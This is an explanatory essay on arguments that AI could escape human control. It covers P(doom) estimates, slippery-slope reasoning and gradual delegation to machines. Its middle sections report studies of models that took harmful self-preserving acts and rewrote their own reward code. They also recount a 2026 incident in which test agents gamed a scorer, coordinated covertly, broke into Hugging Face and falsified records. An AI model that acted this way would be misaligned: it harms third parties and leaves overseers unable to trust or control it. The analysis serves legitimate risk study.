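At 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and good brakes (*a* = 8 m/s²), the car covers 30 metres before the driver brakes and another 25 metres while braking. If the child is 25 metres away, even brakes that stopped the car instantly would be useless. At twice the speed, the car covers 60 metres before the driver brakes.

Wiener warned that an off switch is useless to people who do not yet know they need it. Society also has to agree on what to do, which may take months. If AI systems act, improve or change society fast enough, the damage will happen before people can respond. AI Impacts concludes that people might then have almost no part in choosing their future, and that a future nobody directs will probably be bad for them.

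AI Impacts also lists objections. AI could shorten people's reaction time, much as some cars brake by themselves when a sensor detects an obstacle. But people who used AI to monitor AI would have to trust the monitoring system, as drivers have to trust the sensor. It is also unclear whether civilisation has survived so far because anyone steered it. Similar worries about speed would apply to many technologies, including ones that turned out fine.

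Yudkowsky and Soares think people will get only one try at controlling an AI strong enough to defeat them. Engineers normally learn from failures such as collapsed bridges, but they can safely practise only on AI systems too weak to defeat people, and their methods must then work the first time on a system that could. A critic can reply that the step from the last weak system to the first strong one might be small, so most of what engineers had learned would still apply. The dispute is largely about whether AI abilities grow gradually or in jumps.

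Cappelen and colleagues doubt that oversight could succeed even if the first try went well, because it would have to keep working for thousands of years. Every safety method depends on something fallible, such as a tired supervisor or a faulty switch. If the chance of a fatal failure stayed at 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one within 1,000 years would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If it instead started at 0.1% a year and halved every century, the cumulative chance would never exceed about 18%. Cappelen and colleagues do not expect such a smooth decline, because they think new abilities will sometimes outpace old safety methods and developers will give up some control for more power whenever things have been going well.

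### From defeat to extinction

The four premises support the claim that a superintelligence would defeat humanity better than the claim that it would kill people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would die because a superintelligence that did not care about them would use the Earth's matter and energy for other things, and might want to stop them from building a rival. They do not claim to know how it would win. Someone playing against a top chess program can likewise predict that they will lose without being able to predict the program's moves.

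The chess comparison assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. A beginner could beat the best chess program if the program had only a king and a pawn. So the comparison leads back to Narayanan and Kapoor's question about how much power an AI system would have when the conflict began.

Humans might also survive a defeat. Cappelen and colleagues imagine machines that rule the Earth and leave humans something like a wildlife refuge, or that run the government and otherwise let people flourish. They would count losing the freedom to make meaningful choices as the end of humanity, but not losing political control alone.

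### What tests had shown by 2025

Uuk and colleagues looked for eight traits that would matter in such a conflict. The largest body of evidence concerned strategic deception, which means giving people false beliefs to get something. Of seven assessments, four gave weak evidence for it, one gave weak evidence against it, and two were too flawed to count for much either way. In most of the experiments, researchers had strongly prompted or guided the model, so it is unclear whether it was scheming or playing the part they had set up.

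One study of self-preservation put 16 leading models into invented crises where only a harmful act would let the model keep pursuing its goal. Some models committed the act, but they had no subtler option, and some explained it as good for the company. In a study of *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in how people score a system, researchers trained models on tasks that were progressively easier to cheat at. In fewer than 1% of trials, the models then rewrote the program that calculated their own reward, although nobody had trained them to. Further training did not entirely remove the behaviour.

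The two studies of whether AI systems can copy themselves and survive on other computers had conflicting results. The evidence leaned against models having *situational awareness*, which is knowledge of what they are and whether someone is testing them. The best-designed study found that models failed tasks that tested for it. The evidence was weak even though Uuk and colleagues chose influential studies, which tend to report striking results.

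Better experiments may not be possible for the most dangerous traits, because a laboratory cannot responsibly let a system actually escape to find out whether it can. Something like this happened by accident in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

That month OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. An agent had to break into a program through a particular weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that some tasks were impossible by mistake, and that agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they also discovered that they could leave each other messages. Within a week, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on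 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

The agents had found a way to produce the right flag for any task within hours. But in the reasoning they wrote out as they worked, they expected the scoring program to also check how they had got the flag, so they set out to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone. Some agents ended their own runs early to get information for the others. Agents had falsified part of about 7% of the records that the investigators examined, though only in small tests that were easy to spot.

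The incident supports the second premise better than any of the earlier experiments. OpenAI wanted the agents to solve hacking tasks, but many of them pursued a passing score instead. Philip Torr, an engineer at Oxford, told Scientific American that the goal had been badly specified and that the model "was just doing what it was optimized to do". This was large-scale reward hacking that nobody had staged, and it damaged a real company. It also bears on Grace's example of the house-tidying machine, because these agents did look for strange new routes and kept at it for days.

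The third premise has weaker support. The agents tampered with a check on their work and gained access that nobody had given them, as one would expect from instrumental convergence. But they used this access to pass a test. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary of the report that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The edition of *Brief independent investigation* on the forum LessWrong reports that one agent judged the attack malicious and refused to take part.

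OpenAI was slow to correct the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reported that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack, and that OpenAI called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or did not act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American that monitoring an agent's whole course of action, not just single steps, should be standard, and that he was surprised OpenAI had not been doing it.

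Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks that talk of rogue machines excuses the company. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she argues that basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident, and that OpenAI gains from presenting its models as powerful beings with intentions. If she is right, the incident is poor evidence that good containment would fail. But it still supports the fourth premise, which depends on what people will do as well as what they could do, because one of the richest AI companies in the world ran a hacking test without those practices.

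The incident does not show that AI systems can permanently escape human control. As the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out, the agents reached other companies' systems over the internet, but the models never left OpenAI's computers. As a last resort, someone could have shut those computers down. The agents also did not try to seize power over people, and nobody has shown that they would have resisted a shutdown.

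It is also hard to say how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. Most of the agents in the test never joined the message board. The main model was unusually persistent, and OpenAI had not released it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models were running under reduced safeguards. A heading in OpenAI's technical report claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack, but METR did not check that report. METR's investigators had so much material that they relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read much of it. They did not study what happened after 13 July.

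### Probabilities of extinction

Cappelen and colleagues use their four survival stories to estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity, often written P(doom). They treat the stories as layers of protection and ask how likely each is to work if the earlier ones have failed. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so

P(doom) = (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*),

where *t*, *c*, *a* and *o* are the chances that a technical plateau, a cultural plateau, alignment and oversight succeed. They calculate the result for five imaginary people:

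| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Trusts alignment most | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Trusts a ban most | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's figure is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for each story differ by a factor of only nine. Cappelen and colleagues reject strong optimism because every story faces serious difficulties, and they settle on at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance can stay below 5% only if alignment or oversight has at least a 75% chance of saving humanity when neither plateau happens. The multiplication is sound, but it adds no evidence, so its results are only as good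 as the four guesses that go into it.

Other published estimates vary just as widely. Karnofsky noted that estimates of the risk from misaligned AI run from about 1% to about 99%. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. Yudkowsky and Soares regard extinction as almost certain if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. These estimates are not all directly comparable, because Yudkowsky and Soares assume that someone builds a superintelligence, and Cappelen and colleagues look thousands of years ahead and count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as well as extinction.

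Experts' answers may be inconsistent even within one survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey led by Grace, asked one group of researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5%. Another group was asked how likely the same outcome was to happen because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%, even though this narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one.

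Estimates of the risk of human extinction are hard to check. We can test a weather forecaster by looking at whether it rained on about 70% of the days when she gave a 70% chance of rain. But human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to record it. We have no set of similar planets from which to calculate a frequency, and a forecaster's good record on elections or oil prices may not carry over to unprecedented events. Years without a catastrophe would also be weak evidence. If one person puts the risk at 5% over the next century, another puts it at 50%, and both assume a constant risk each year, ten safe years would shift the odds toward the lower estimate by only about 7%.

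## What a slippery-slope argument is, and when it is a good one

A *slippery-slope argument* is an argument against a first step on the ground that it will probably lead, by further steps, to a bad outcome. People who fear a gradual loss of control make this argument when they object even to early steps that look harmless.

Slippery-slope arguments are common in debates about euthanasia, gun control and free speech. According to the philosopher Douglas Walton's *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument* (2015), the earliest known author to define the form in a book on informal logic was Alfred Sidgwick, who called it the "thin edge of the wedge" objection in 1910. Logic textbooks usually list it as a fallacy, an argument that seems convincing but should not convince anyone. Some add that it is not always fallacious, so we have to look at how it works before judging a particular case.

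### The parts of the argument

The philosopher Hugh LaFollette (2005), in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, reduces the argument to four lines:

1. Action *x* is permissible at first sight.
2. If we do *x*, a series of small, similar steps will probably lead to situation *y*.
3. Situation *y* is immoral.
4. So *x* is probably immoral.

Some opponents of physician-assisted suicide make a slippery-slope argument. They may grant that a doctor does nothing wrong by helping a dying patient who begs for it. But they argue that other doctors will then make slightly wider exceptions, the profession will gradually lose its horror of killing, and eventually some doctor will kill a patient who should have lived. The first doctor would not have made the last one do it, and the two may never have met.

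The second line distinguishes a slippery slope from other warnings about bad results. If a government raised the speed limit to 90 miles per hour, more people would die on the roads, which we can predict from earlier increases without any chain of steps. LaFollette thinks that people with evidence this good simply present it, so those who resort to a slippery slope usually have weak evidence. Hinton (2020), in *Slippery Slopes Revisited*, treats every slope made of causes and effects as an ordinary argument from consequences. Under either label, someone who predicts a bad outcome through ten steps has to defend each step.

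Walton adds a point at which the person on the slope can no longer stop. His example is Alice, a student who is offered heroin at a party, and her father Bob, who tells her not to try it even once. Walton's scheme has six premises:

- Alice is considering an action, *A*₀.
- *A*₀ would lead to *A*₁, which would lead to *A*₂, and so on up to *A*ₙ.
- Part of this sequence is a grey zone, and nobody can say exactly where it begins or ends.
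- Alice can stop until she reaches some unknown point in the grey zone.
- After that point she cannot stop, and she will go on to *A*ₙ.
- *A*ₙ is a catastrophe.

Bob concludes that Alice should not do *A*₀. He can also explain the *drivers*, Walton's term for what would push her from one step to the next. The first driver is pleasure. Later her body needs the drug, and withdrawal makes her ill if she tries to stop. Some people become addicted much faster than others, so Alice cannot know how many doses she could take safely.

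Alice might answer her father's warning by promising to stop before the grey zone, but to keep that promise she would have to know where the zone starts. The promise would be more convincing if she could set a clear limit in advance and rely on herself to keep to it. Walton calls such a limit a *bright line*, and considers whether one exists to be among the most important questions to ask about any slippery slope. Courts and legislatures draw bright lines all the time, and refine them as new cases come up.

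People who make slippery-slope arguments in public debates usually leave out most of the premises. On 3 February 2015, Britain became the first country to allow the creation of babies with genetic material from three people, to spare children from faults in their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Opponents called it the first step towards designer babies. *The Economist* replied that approving one procedure does not mean automatically approving others. Walton thinks this reply succeeds against the argument as stated, because the opponents named only the first step and the last. It would not refute a fuller version, because a first step can be dangerous even if the later ones don't follow automatically.

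### Causal and logical slopes

In a *causal* slippery slope, each step makes the next more likely, while in a *logical* one, accepting a step leaves no principled reason to refuse the next. Showing that the later steps are unlikely refutes a causal argument but not a logical one, which is about what people would be committed to accepting.

In *Slippery Slope Arguments*, Jefferson describes two kinds of logical slope. One goes directly from the first case to the last. For example, the legal scholar John Keown argued that a doctor who agrees to a patient's request for euthanasia must already have judged that the patient would be better off dead. That judgement would apply equally to a patient who cannot ask. Supporters of voluntary euthanasia can answer that the request matters in itself, as consent does in surgery, so there is a principled difference between the two patients.

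The other kind passes through many cases, each hardly different from the one before. It rests on the *sorites paradox*, named after the Greek word for a heap and attributed to the ancient philosopher Eubulides. A million grains of sand make a heap. If you take one grain away from a heap, you still have a heap. Applying that rule 999,999 times leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap, even though each step looks right.

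Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) give a medical version in *The Slippery Slope Argument*. A foetus can feel at the moment of birth. One second cannot make the difference between feeling and not feeling, so the foetus could also feel one second earlier, and one second before that, and so on back to conception. But we could equally start with a fertilised egg, which cannot feel, and move forward one second at a time until we had "proved" that a newborn baby cannot feel either. Because the same method leads to contradictory conclusions, it gives us no reason to believe either.

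Philosophers still disagree about how to solve the paradox, but they widely agree that slippery-slope arguments of this kind are invalid. Two ends of a scale can be really different even if no exact point divides them. A town that sets its speed limit at 30 miles per hour could have chosen 28 or 32 with much the same results. The choice is slightly arbitrary, but the town still has reason to forbid driving at 80.

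A bad logical argument can still help cause a slide, because people may act on similarities that should not have convinced them. Jefferson borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. The forger Han van Meegeren sold his own paintings as Vermeers, and the later ones were worse. Experts compared each new painting with a set of "Vermeers" that already included his earlier forgeries, so it did not look out of place. Once they removed all the forgeries from the set, they could see how bad the late ones were.

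In law, logic and causation are especially hard to separate. Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, point out that public decisions usually need a justification, which people can reuse in the next case. In 1989, the US Supreme Court considered the case of Gregory Lee Johnson, whom Texas had convicted of burning an American flag at a protest. Justice William Brennan asked whether a government that could forbid this could also forbid people to burn state flags, copies of the presidential seal or the Constitution. He saw no way to choose the protected symbols without imposing the judges' political preferences. Because courts have to treat like cases alike, a ruling that makes the next case look similar also makes the court more likely to rule the same way in that case.

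### Four mechanisms

LaFollette imagines someone who warns two devoted parents that if they go out to dinner without their children, they will end up spending the children's college fund on a cruise. The warning is silly because nothing about one dinner makes the cruise more likely. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) asks how a decision A, which you might like, could make other people more likely to bring about a decision B, which you oppose. His main example is the claim that gun registration would lead to gun confiscation.

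The first decision may lower the cost of the second. Without a gun register, a government may have to search every home to confiscate guns, which would be expensive and would anger even people who own none. Once owners have registered, the police can go straight to their addresses, and the register might also give them legal grounds for a search. Registration can therefore create a majority for confiscation without changing anyone's views. Suppose 40% of voters want confiscation whatever it costs and another 15% want it only if it is cheap. Support would rise from 40% to 55% once registration made confiscation cheap.

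The first decision may also change people's attitudes. In *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, Volokh argues that many people infer from a law's existence that the reasons for it are probably sound. If a country allowed assisted dying to spare terminally ill patients pain, some voters might come to accept pain as a sufficient reason and apply it to patients who are not dying. A new law also changes which proposals look extreme. A ban on all handguns looks drastic in a country with no ban, but Volokh suggests that after a ban on small, cheap handguns, it may look like a moderate step between that ban and a ban on all firearms. Some campaigners count on such effects. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wanted to disarm the public, wrote that the real justification for banning assault weapons was to "desensitize the public" ahead of confiscation.

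People also tolerate small changes that they would resist if they came all at once. Suppose a law allows assisted dying for patients with six months to live. A legislator who would never vote to abolish the limit might not think it worth fighting an increase to nine months, and a few years later another might feel the same about twelve. Busy people have a good reason to ignore small changes, because opposing each one takes time and each one does them little harm. Libertarians often compare this tolerance to a frog that jumps out of hot water but stays in cold water that is slowly heated. Volokh repeats the story in *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes* but says he has not checked it, and the argument does not depend on it.

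Finally, the first decision can shift political power, by weakening the people who would have stopped later steps or strengthening those who want to go further. If gun registration is enough of a nuisance, fewer people will buy guns, and there will be fewer owners to vote against confiscation. A country that lets private clinics sell a new treatment creates businesses with money to lobby for looser rules.

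All four mechanisms can work even if there is a good distinction between A and B. Volokh says the important question is whether other citizens, judges and legislators will draw the line there, and sometimes a small group of swing voters decides this. But A can also make B less likely. Registration might rouse gun owners to organise, or work so badly that voters lose faith in gun control. In this example, Volokh finds only the lower cost and the easier legal searches fairly plausible.

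Historical cases rarely show which mechanism was at work, or whether any was. England, New York City and Australia all confiscated some kinds of guns after requiring owners to register them. But the same public mood could have produced both laws, and nobody can check whether confiscation would have happened without registration.

### The arithmetic of many steps

To find the probability that a whole chain of steps will happen, we multiply the probabilities of the steps, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Even quite likely steps can add up to an unlikely chain:

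| Probability of each step | After 3 steps | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Ten steps that each have a 90% chance will probably not all happen. People who find every step plausible can easily miss this. But we cannot refute a slippery slope just by counting its steps, because a critic can always divide a step in two. If we split a 90% step into two equally likely halves, each half has a chance of about 95%, and the chance of both is still 90%.

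The table also assumes that each step gets only one chance, but political proposals often get many. Suppose a bill to widen an assisted-dying law has a 20% chance of passing each year, and no later parliament would repeal it. The chance that it fails 20 years in a row is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, so it has about a 99% chance of passing within 20 years.

A long chain of steps can also become likely to be completed if each step can be tried repeatedly over enough time. Suppose ten such bills have to pass in order, at most one a year, and each has a 20% chance of passing each year once its turn comes. The chance that all ten have passed is about 0.3% after 20 years, about 56% after 50 years, and more than 99% after 100 years. Anyone who predicts a slide should therefore say how long it will take.

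Pressure in one direction makes an outcome nearly certain only if people can't undo the step. If parliament has a 20% chance each year of passing the bill when it is not in force, and a 20% chance of repealing it when it is, the law will be in force only about half the time in the long run. If the chance of repeal is 5%, it will be in force about 80% of the time.

A high probability of the final outcome is still not enough reason to refuse the first step, because the outcome might have happened anyway. Suppose a country that introduces voluntary identity cards has a 35% chance of ending up with compulsory ones, but would have a 30% chance even without the voluntary scheme. Refusing the scheme would reduce the risk by only five percentage points.

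They also have to compare this reduction with what they would give up. Call the benefit of the first step *G* and the harm of the final outcome *H*, measured in the same units. If the first step raises the probability of the outcome from *p*₀ to *p*₁, it does more harm than good when

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H* > *G*.

If the voluntary cards do 10 units of good and compulsory cards would do 100 units of harm, a five-point increase in risk adds only 5 units of expected harm, and the country should go ahead. If the chance without the scheme were 5%, the increase would be 30 points, adding 30 units of expected harm, and the country should refuse. A very bad outcome can justify refusing a first step even if the slide is unlikely. But this makes it tempting to exaggerate the harm, since a large enough *H* will justify refusal even with almost no evidence that the slide would happen.

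### Why such arguments persuade people

The psychologists Adam Corner, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford tested whether people take probability and harm into account in this way. For their 2006 paper, 60 psychology students at Cardiff University each read four slippery-slope arguments and rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 10. The topics were identity cards, voluntary euthanasia, newspaper deliveries to a small shop, and postal deliveries to houses with vicious dogs. The researchers varied how likely the predicted outcome seemed and how bad it was.

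In one version of the euthanasia argument, the feared outcome was "medical murder", and the British Medical Association warned that clear guidelines would be hard to write. In another, the fear was that other patients would feel their lives were less worthwhile, and the association said that most patients were unconcerned. The students gave the highest ratings when the outcome was both likely and very bad, and the lowest when it was unlikely and only moderately bad. Corner and colleagues concluded that people do not treat all slippery-slope arguments alike. They had also expected probability and harm to strengthen each other's effect, as if multiplied, but this interaction was not statistically significant, which they attributed to the size of the study.

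The students might have reasoned sensibly about probability but been wrong to think that slides happen, so the team looked for a process that could cause one. When people learn that a borderline case belongs to a category, they may stretch the category to include other cases near it. If a vet says that a dog weighing 10 kilograms is underweight, you will probably assume the same of a similar dog weighing 10.5.

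To test this, the team invented a dispute in Finland over which areas should count as places of outstanding natural beauty because they had unusually many species of large animals. Areas with 224 and 259 species qualified, while areas with 114 and 149 did not. The researchers told some students that another qualifying area had 194 species, and told others that it had 218. The students then considered an area with 179 species. That number was closer to a qualifying area's if the extra area had 194 species, but closer to a rejected area's if it had 218. Some students classified the new area, while others rated a slippery-slope argument about it.

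Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, tested this idea in three main experiments. In the first, people found slippery-slope arguments stronger when the predicted outcome was more probable. In the second, they found the arguments stronger when they had seen similar items put in the same category. Jefferson reports that people who learned that a similar area had qualified for a category also became more likely to say that the doubtful area should qualify. In the third, people's confidence in their classifications predicted how strong they found the argument, and this link depended on how similar the two ends of the slope were. Jefferson adds that when the arguments concerned punishments for crimes, people were more convinced if the first and last crimes were alike.

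People are therefore right to be persuaded when the cases really are similar and the decision-makers will stretch the category. But the experiments do not show how often this happens outside a laboratory. Nobody can measure the similarity of two moral cases by comparing numbers, as people could with the Finnish areas. In 2004 the Family Research Council, an American Christian group, warned that same-sex marriage would lead to marriage between people and animals. Jefferson suggests that some people may honestly have found this plausible because they thought both equally unnatural. They misjudged the risk because they did not understand which distinctions mattered to everyone else.

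Some people may also accept these arguments because they think about them only briefly. Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch (2025), in *And the Next Thing You Know*, ran 15 studies in four countries, including one that analysed Reddit posts. According to PsyPost, political conservatives were more likely to endorse slippery-slope arguments, largely because they relied more on intuition. An argument that people accept quickly can still be sound.

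### The case against using them

According to Walton, the philosopher Trudy Govier argued in 1982 that slippery-slope arguments can contain many mistakes but need not contain any. For example, someone using one may treat a vague boundary as if it didn't exist, or call an outcome inevitable when it is only possible.

LaFollette agrees that some of these arguments are sound, but he would avoid them in moral and political debate. They are often vague, and they sway people even when the details are missing. He thinks we can always find another argument that makes the same point. He also objects to how people have used them to defend the status quo. In 1846 an American preacher opposed freeing enslaved people because a Black man might then become a governor, a legislator or a judge. Black Americans did later hold all of these offices, but the preacher was wrong to think that this outcome was bad.

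The philosopher Thomas Douglas draws on such cases to raise a general doubt about slippery-slope arguments. If future people will accept what we now reject, that is some evidence that they will be right. The evidence is weak if they have been pressured, misled or deprived of alternatives, and there is no such evidence if a minority forces the outcome on everyone else. An addict's later wish for heroin, for example, would not show that Alice's father was wrong.

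Another objection is that we can already tell the first step from the last, so we should be able to tell them apart later. This is a good reply to someone who predicts that everyone will become confused. But the people who decide later may have different values from ours, or a new reason to cross the line. For example, a gun register makes guns easier to find, which could give people a reason to support a ban even if they clearly see the difference between a register and a ban.

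The legal philosopher David Enoch argued in 2001 that slippery-slope arguments are self-defeating. *Evaluating the Meta-Slope* (Corner and Hahn, 2007) explains that he used a slippery-slope argument to show this. He argued that these arguments are strong only because people are bad at sticking to distinctions. People who use good slippery-slope arguments will therefore also be bad at sticking to the distinction between good ones and bad ones. Because they will end up accepting bad ones, Enoch concluded that they should not start using slippery-slope arguments at all.

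Enoch uses a slippery-slope argument to reject slippery-slope arguments, but he can say that he is only borrowing his opponents' assumptions. If they trust arguments of this kind, they should trust his. Corner and Hahn reject his argument on conceptual and empirical grounds. The Cardiff experiments count against it, because the students distinguished between stronger and weaker arguments, though only over a single session. Enoch's argument also depends on people losing sight of a distinction, but not all slippery slopes work that way. For example, someone can believe that a gun register makes confiscation cheaper without becoming more likely to accept a weak argument about designer babies.

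If we took every slippery-slope argument seriously, we could hardly do anything. Volokh notes that creating a police force might lead to arming it, then to some officers shooting innocent people, and eventually to a police state. This has happened in some places, yet people accept the risk because they need the police. People who fear a slide may also block a good law that nearly everyone wants. Volokh proposes making the slide less likely so that they can accept the first step. For example, if a constitution protects gun ownership but not absolutely, owners can agree to a modest restriction with less fear that it will lead to confiscation.

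### Questions to ask of any slippery slope

1. What are the first step, the last step and the steps in between?
2. What would make each step lead to the next, and does it affect the people who will actually decide?
3. How likely is each step once the earlier ones have happened, and how many chances will it get?
4. How likely is the bad outcome if people refuse the first step?
5. Until what point could people stop or go back, and would they know when they were about to pass it?
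6. Where could they draw a line, and who would have both the power and a reason to defend it?
7. Is the outcome really bad, or only unfamiliar?
8. What good would people give up by refusing the first step, and could refusing start a slide of its own?

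## The slippery-slope argument about AI, premise by premise

In April 2000, Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay *Why the future doesn't need us* in the magazine *Wired* (Joy, 2000). It quotes a passage that had troubled him since he read it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The passage describes imagined machines that can do everything better than people. People might "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that they would have to accept whatever the machines decided. The passage does not predict that people would hand over power on purpose, or that the machines would seize it.

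The drift would begin with people letting machines make more decisions because the machines made better ones. Society would also grow more complicated, until people could no longer make the decisions that kept it running. By then they would depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would be suicide. If people kept control instead, the author thought, a small elite would hold it and would no longer need anyone else's work.

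Kurzweil's readers learn only on the next page that Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", wrote the passage. His bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. One bomb gravely injured a friend of Joy's, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but he did not think this answered the argument. Joy was right. Kaczynski's crimes would be a reason to distrust any facts that readers had to take on his word, but the passage contains almost none. Its argument depends on whether people would behave as he predicted, which readers can judge for themselves.

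Joy discussed these ideas with Danny Hillis, a computer designer. Kurzweil had predicted that people would merge with robots, and Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis seemed at peace with this, but for someone who fears a slippery slope, this gradual adjustment is the problem, because people who get used to each change may never find a moment to object.

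### Three later versions

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* begins with human drivers, who may soon be at a disadvantage and become rare. The same could happen wherever people now use their judgement. If AI systems become much better at making decisions, people will give them most of the decisions that matter and lose control of the future. AI Impacts adds that the systems could take over decisions that nobody gave them, because they would be good at manipulating situations. It concludes that the future would be bad by human standards, whereas Kaczynski thought nobody could guess what the machines would do.

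AI Impacts also gives the main objection. People do not generally seem to lose power when they own software far more capable than they are, even if it makes many decisions for them. A driver who follows a satnav's every turn still chooses the destination. The objection is weaker when people cannot judge how well the software is serving them. AI Impacts quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who imagined an eight-year-old inheriting a trillion-dollar company and having to hire an adult to run it. Many adults apply, and he cannot tell from interviews or trial periods which of them want to serve his interests.

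Alexandr Wang warned against a "handover" to AI in 2026. A year earlier, he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which describes such a handover and calls it "erosion of control". In Kaczynski's version, people delegate because they get better results. *Superintelligence Strategy* adds that competition forces them to. Once AI sets the pace of business, a company needs more AI to keep up, first for emails and later for whole departments and supply chains. People lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching off the AI becomes as disruptive as shutting down the power grid. A country that removed AI from its armed forces would be at the mercy of one that did not. So even people who see the danger have a reason to hand over more control.

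*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes how a chief executive could lose control without losing her job. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, imagines that her competitors use AI to make faster and better decisions, and she gets an AI system too. It does what she wants, but she understands very little of how. It also gives her advice that is repeatedly good, and eventually she may do nothing but click "yes, go ahead". Aguirre considers this the more positive scenario because no AI system has seized power, but making AI systems obedient would not prevent it.

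### One argument in four premises

These versions can be combined into one argument:

1. Each delegation is reasonable when people make it.
2. Each delegation makes the next more likely, or makes refusing it more costly.
3. People will not stop in time.
4. The end state is catastrophic, and people cannot undo it.

If all four premises are true, people who keep delegating are heading for catastrophe. But whether they should refuse to delegate at all also depends on what they would lose by refusing.

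Premise 1 is a judgement about individual decisions. It becomes a logical slippery slope only if someone adds that whatever justified the last delegation will also justify the next. Premise 2 is causal, so evidence about how companies and governments behave can support or refute it. Premise 3 is also a prediction about behaviour, but the behaviour could have a logical basis, since people might keep going because they see no good reason to stop at one point rather than another. Premise 4 combines a forecast with a judgement about which futures are bad.

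Premise 1 makes the argument more worrying, although it may look like a concession to people who favour delegation. If every dangerous delegation is reasonable, people can't avoid catastrophe just by judging each case well, as they could if the dangerous delegations were all foolish. Philosophers and economists have described at least two ways in which reasonable steps can add up to a bad result.

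### The self-torturer

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has settings from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. Once a week he may turn the dial up one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it down. After 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, he could have $10 million, but he would be in so much pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

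Every week he has the same good reason to turn the dial, since he gets $10,000 and feels no worse. He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls such preferences *intransitive*. They form a loop, so he cannot rank the settings from best to worst. If he follows his preference each week, he will end up in agony.

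One response is that each turn of the dial does harm him, but too little for him to notice. Suppose the harm of living at setting *n* is equivalent to losing 20*n*² dollars. His overall gain is then

10,000*n* − 20*n*².

His net gain is highest at setting 250, where he has received $2.5 million and suffered harm worth $1.25 million. Moving to setting 251 would pay him $10,000 but do him $10,020 worth of harm. At setting 500 he is no better off than when he started, and at 1,000 he is $10 million worse off. On this view, he makes his first mistake at setting 251, although he feels nothing to warn him. If delegation to AI works in the same way, premise 1 is false, because the later delegations look reasonable but aren't.

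Quinn thought the man does have good reason to prefer each setting to the one below it, which makes it hard to explain what he does wrong by going all the way to 1,000. Quinn's answer was that he should choose a sensible stopping point at the start and stick to it. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that a man who ended up at 1,000 without ever making a plan has also gone wrong. The philosophers Tenenbaum and Raffman think the mistake lies in the whole series of choices and need not lie in any one of them. Similarly, an author can skip any particular hour of writing and still finish her book, but she can't skip them all.

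White proposes that we judge the man by the plan he should have made, whether or not he made it. If that is right, an organisation that gradually hands everything over to AI can't defend itself by pointing out that it never set a limit.

Like the self-torturer, someone delegating to AI gets a clear benefit from each step and suffers a loss too small to notice. The self-torturer has no rivals who would overtake him if he stopped, so his case also shows that people could slide without competition. But Quinn stipulates that the man can never turn the dial down, whereas people can reverse many early delegations. Someone who makes the slippery-slope argument about AI has to show that delegations will stop being reversible.

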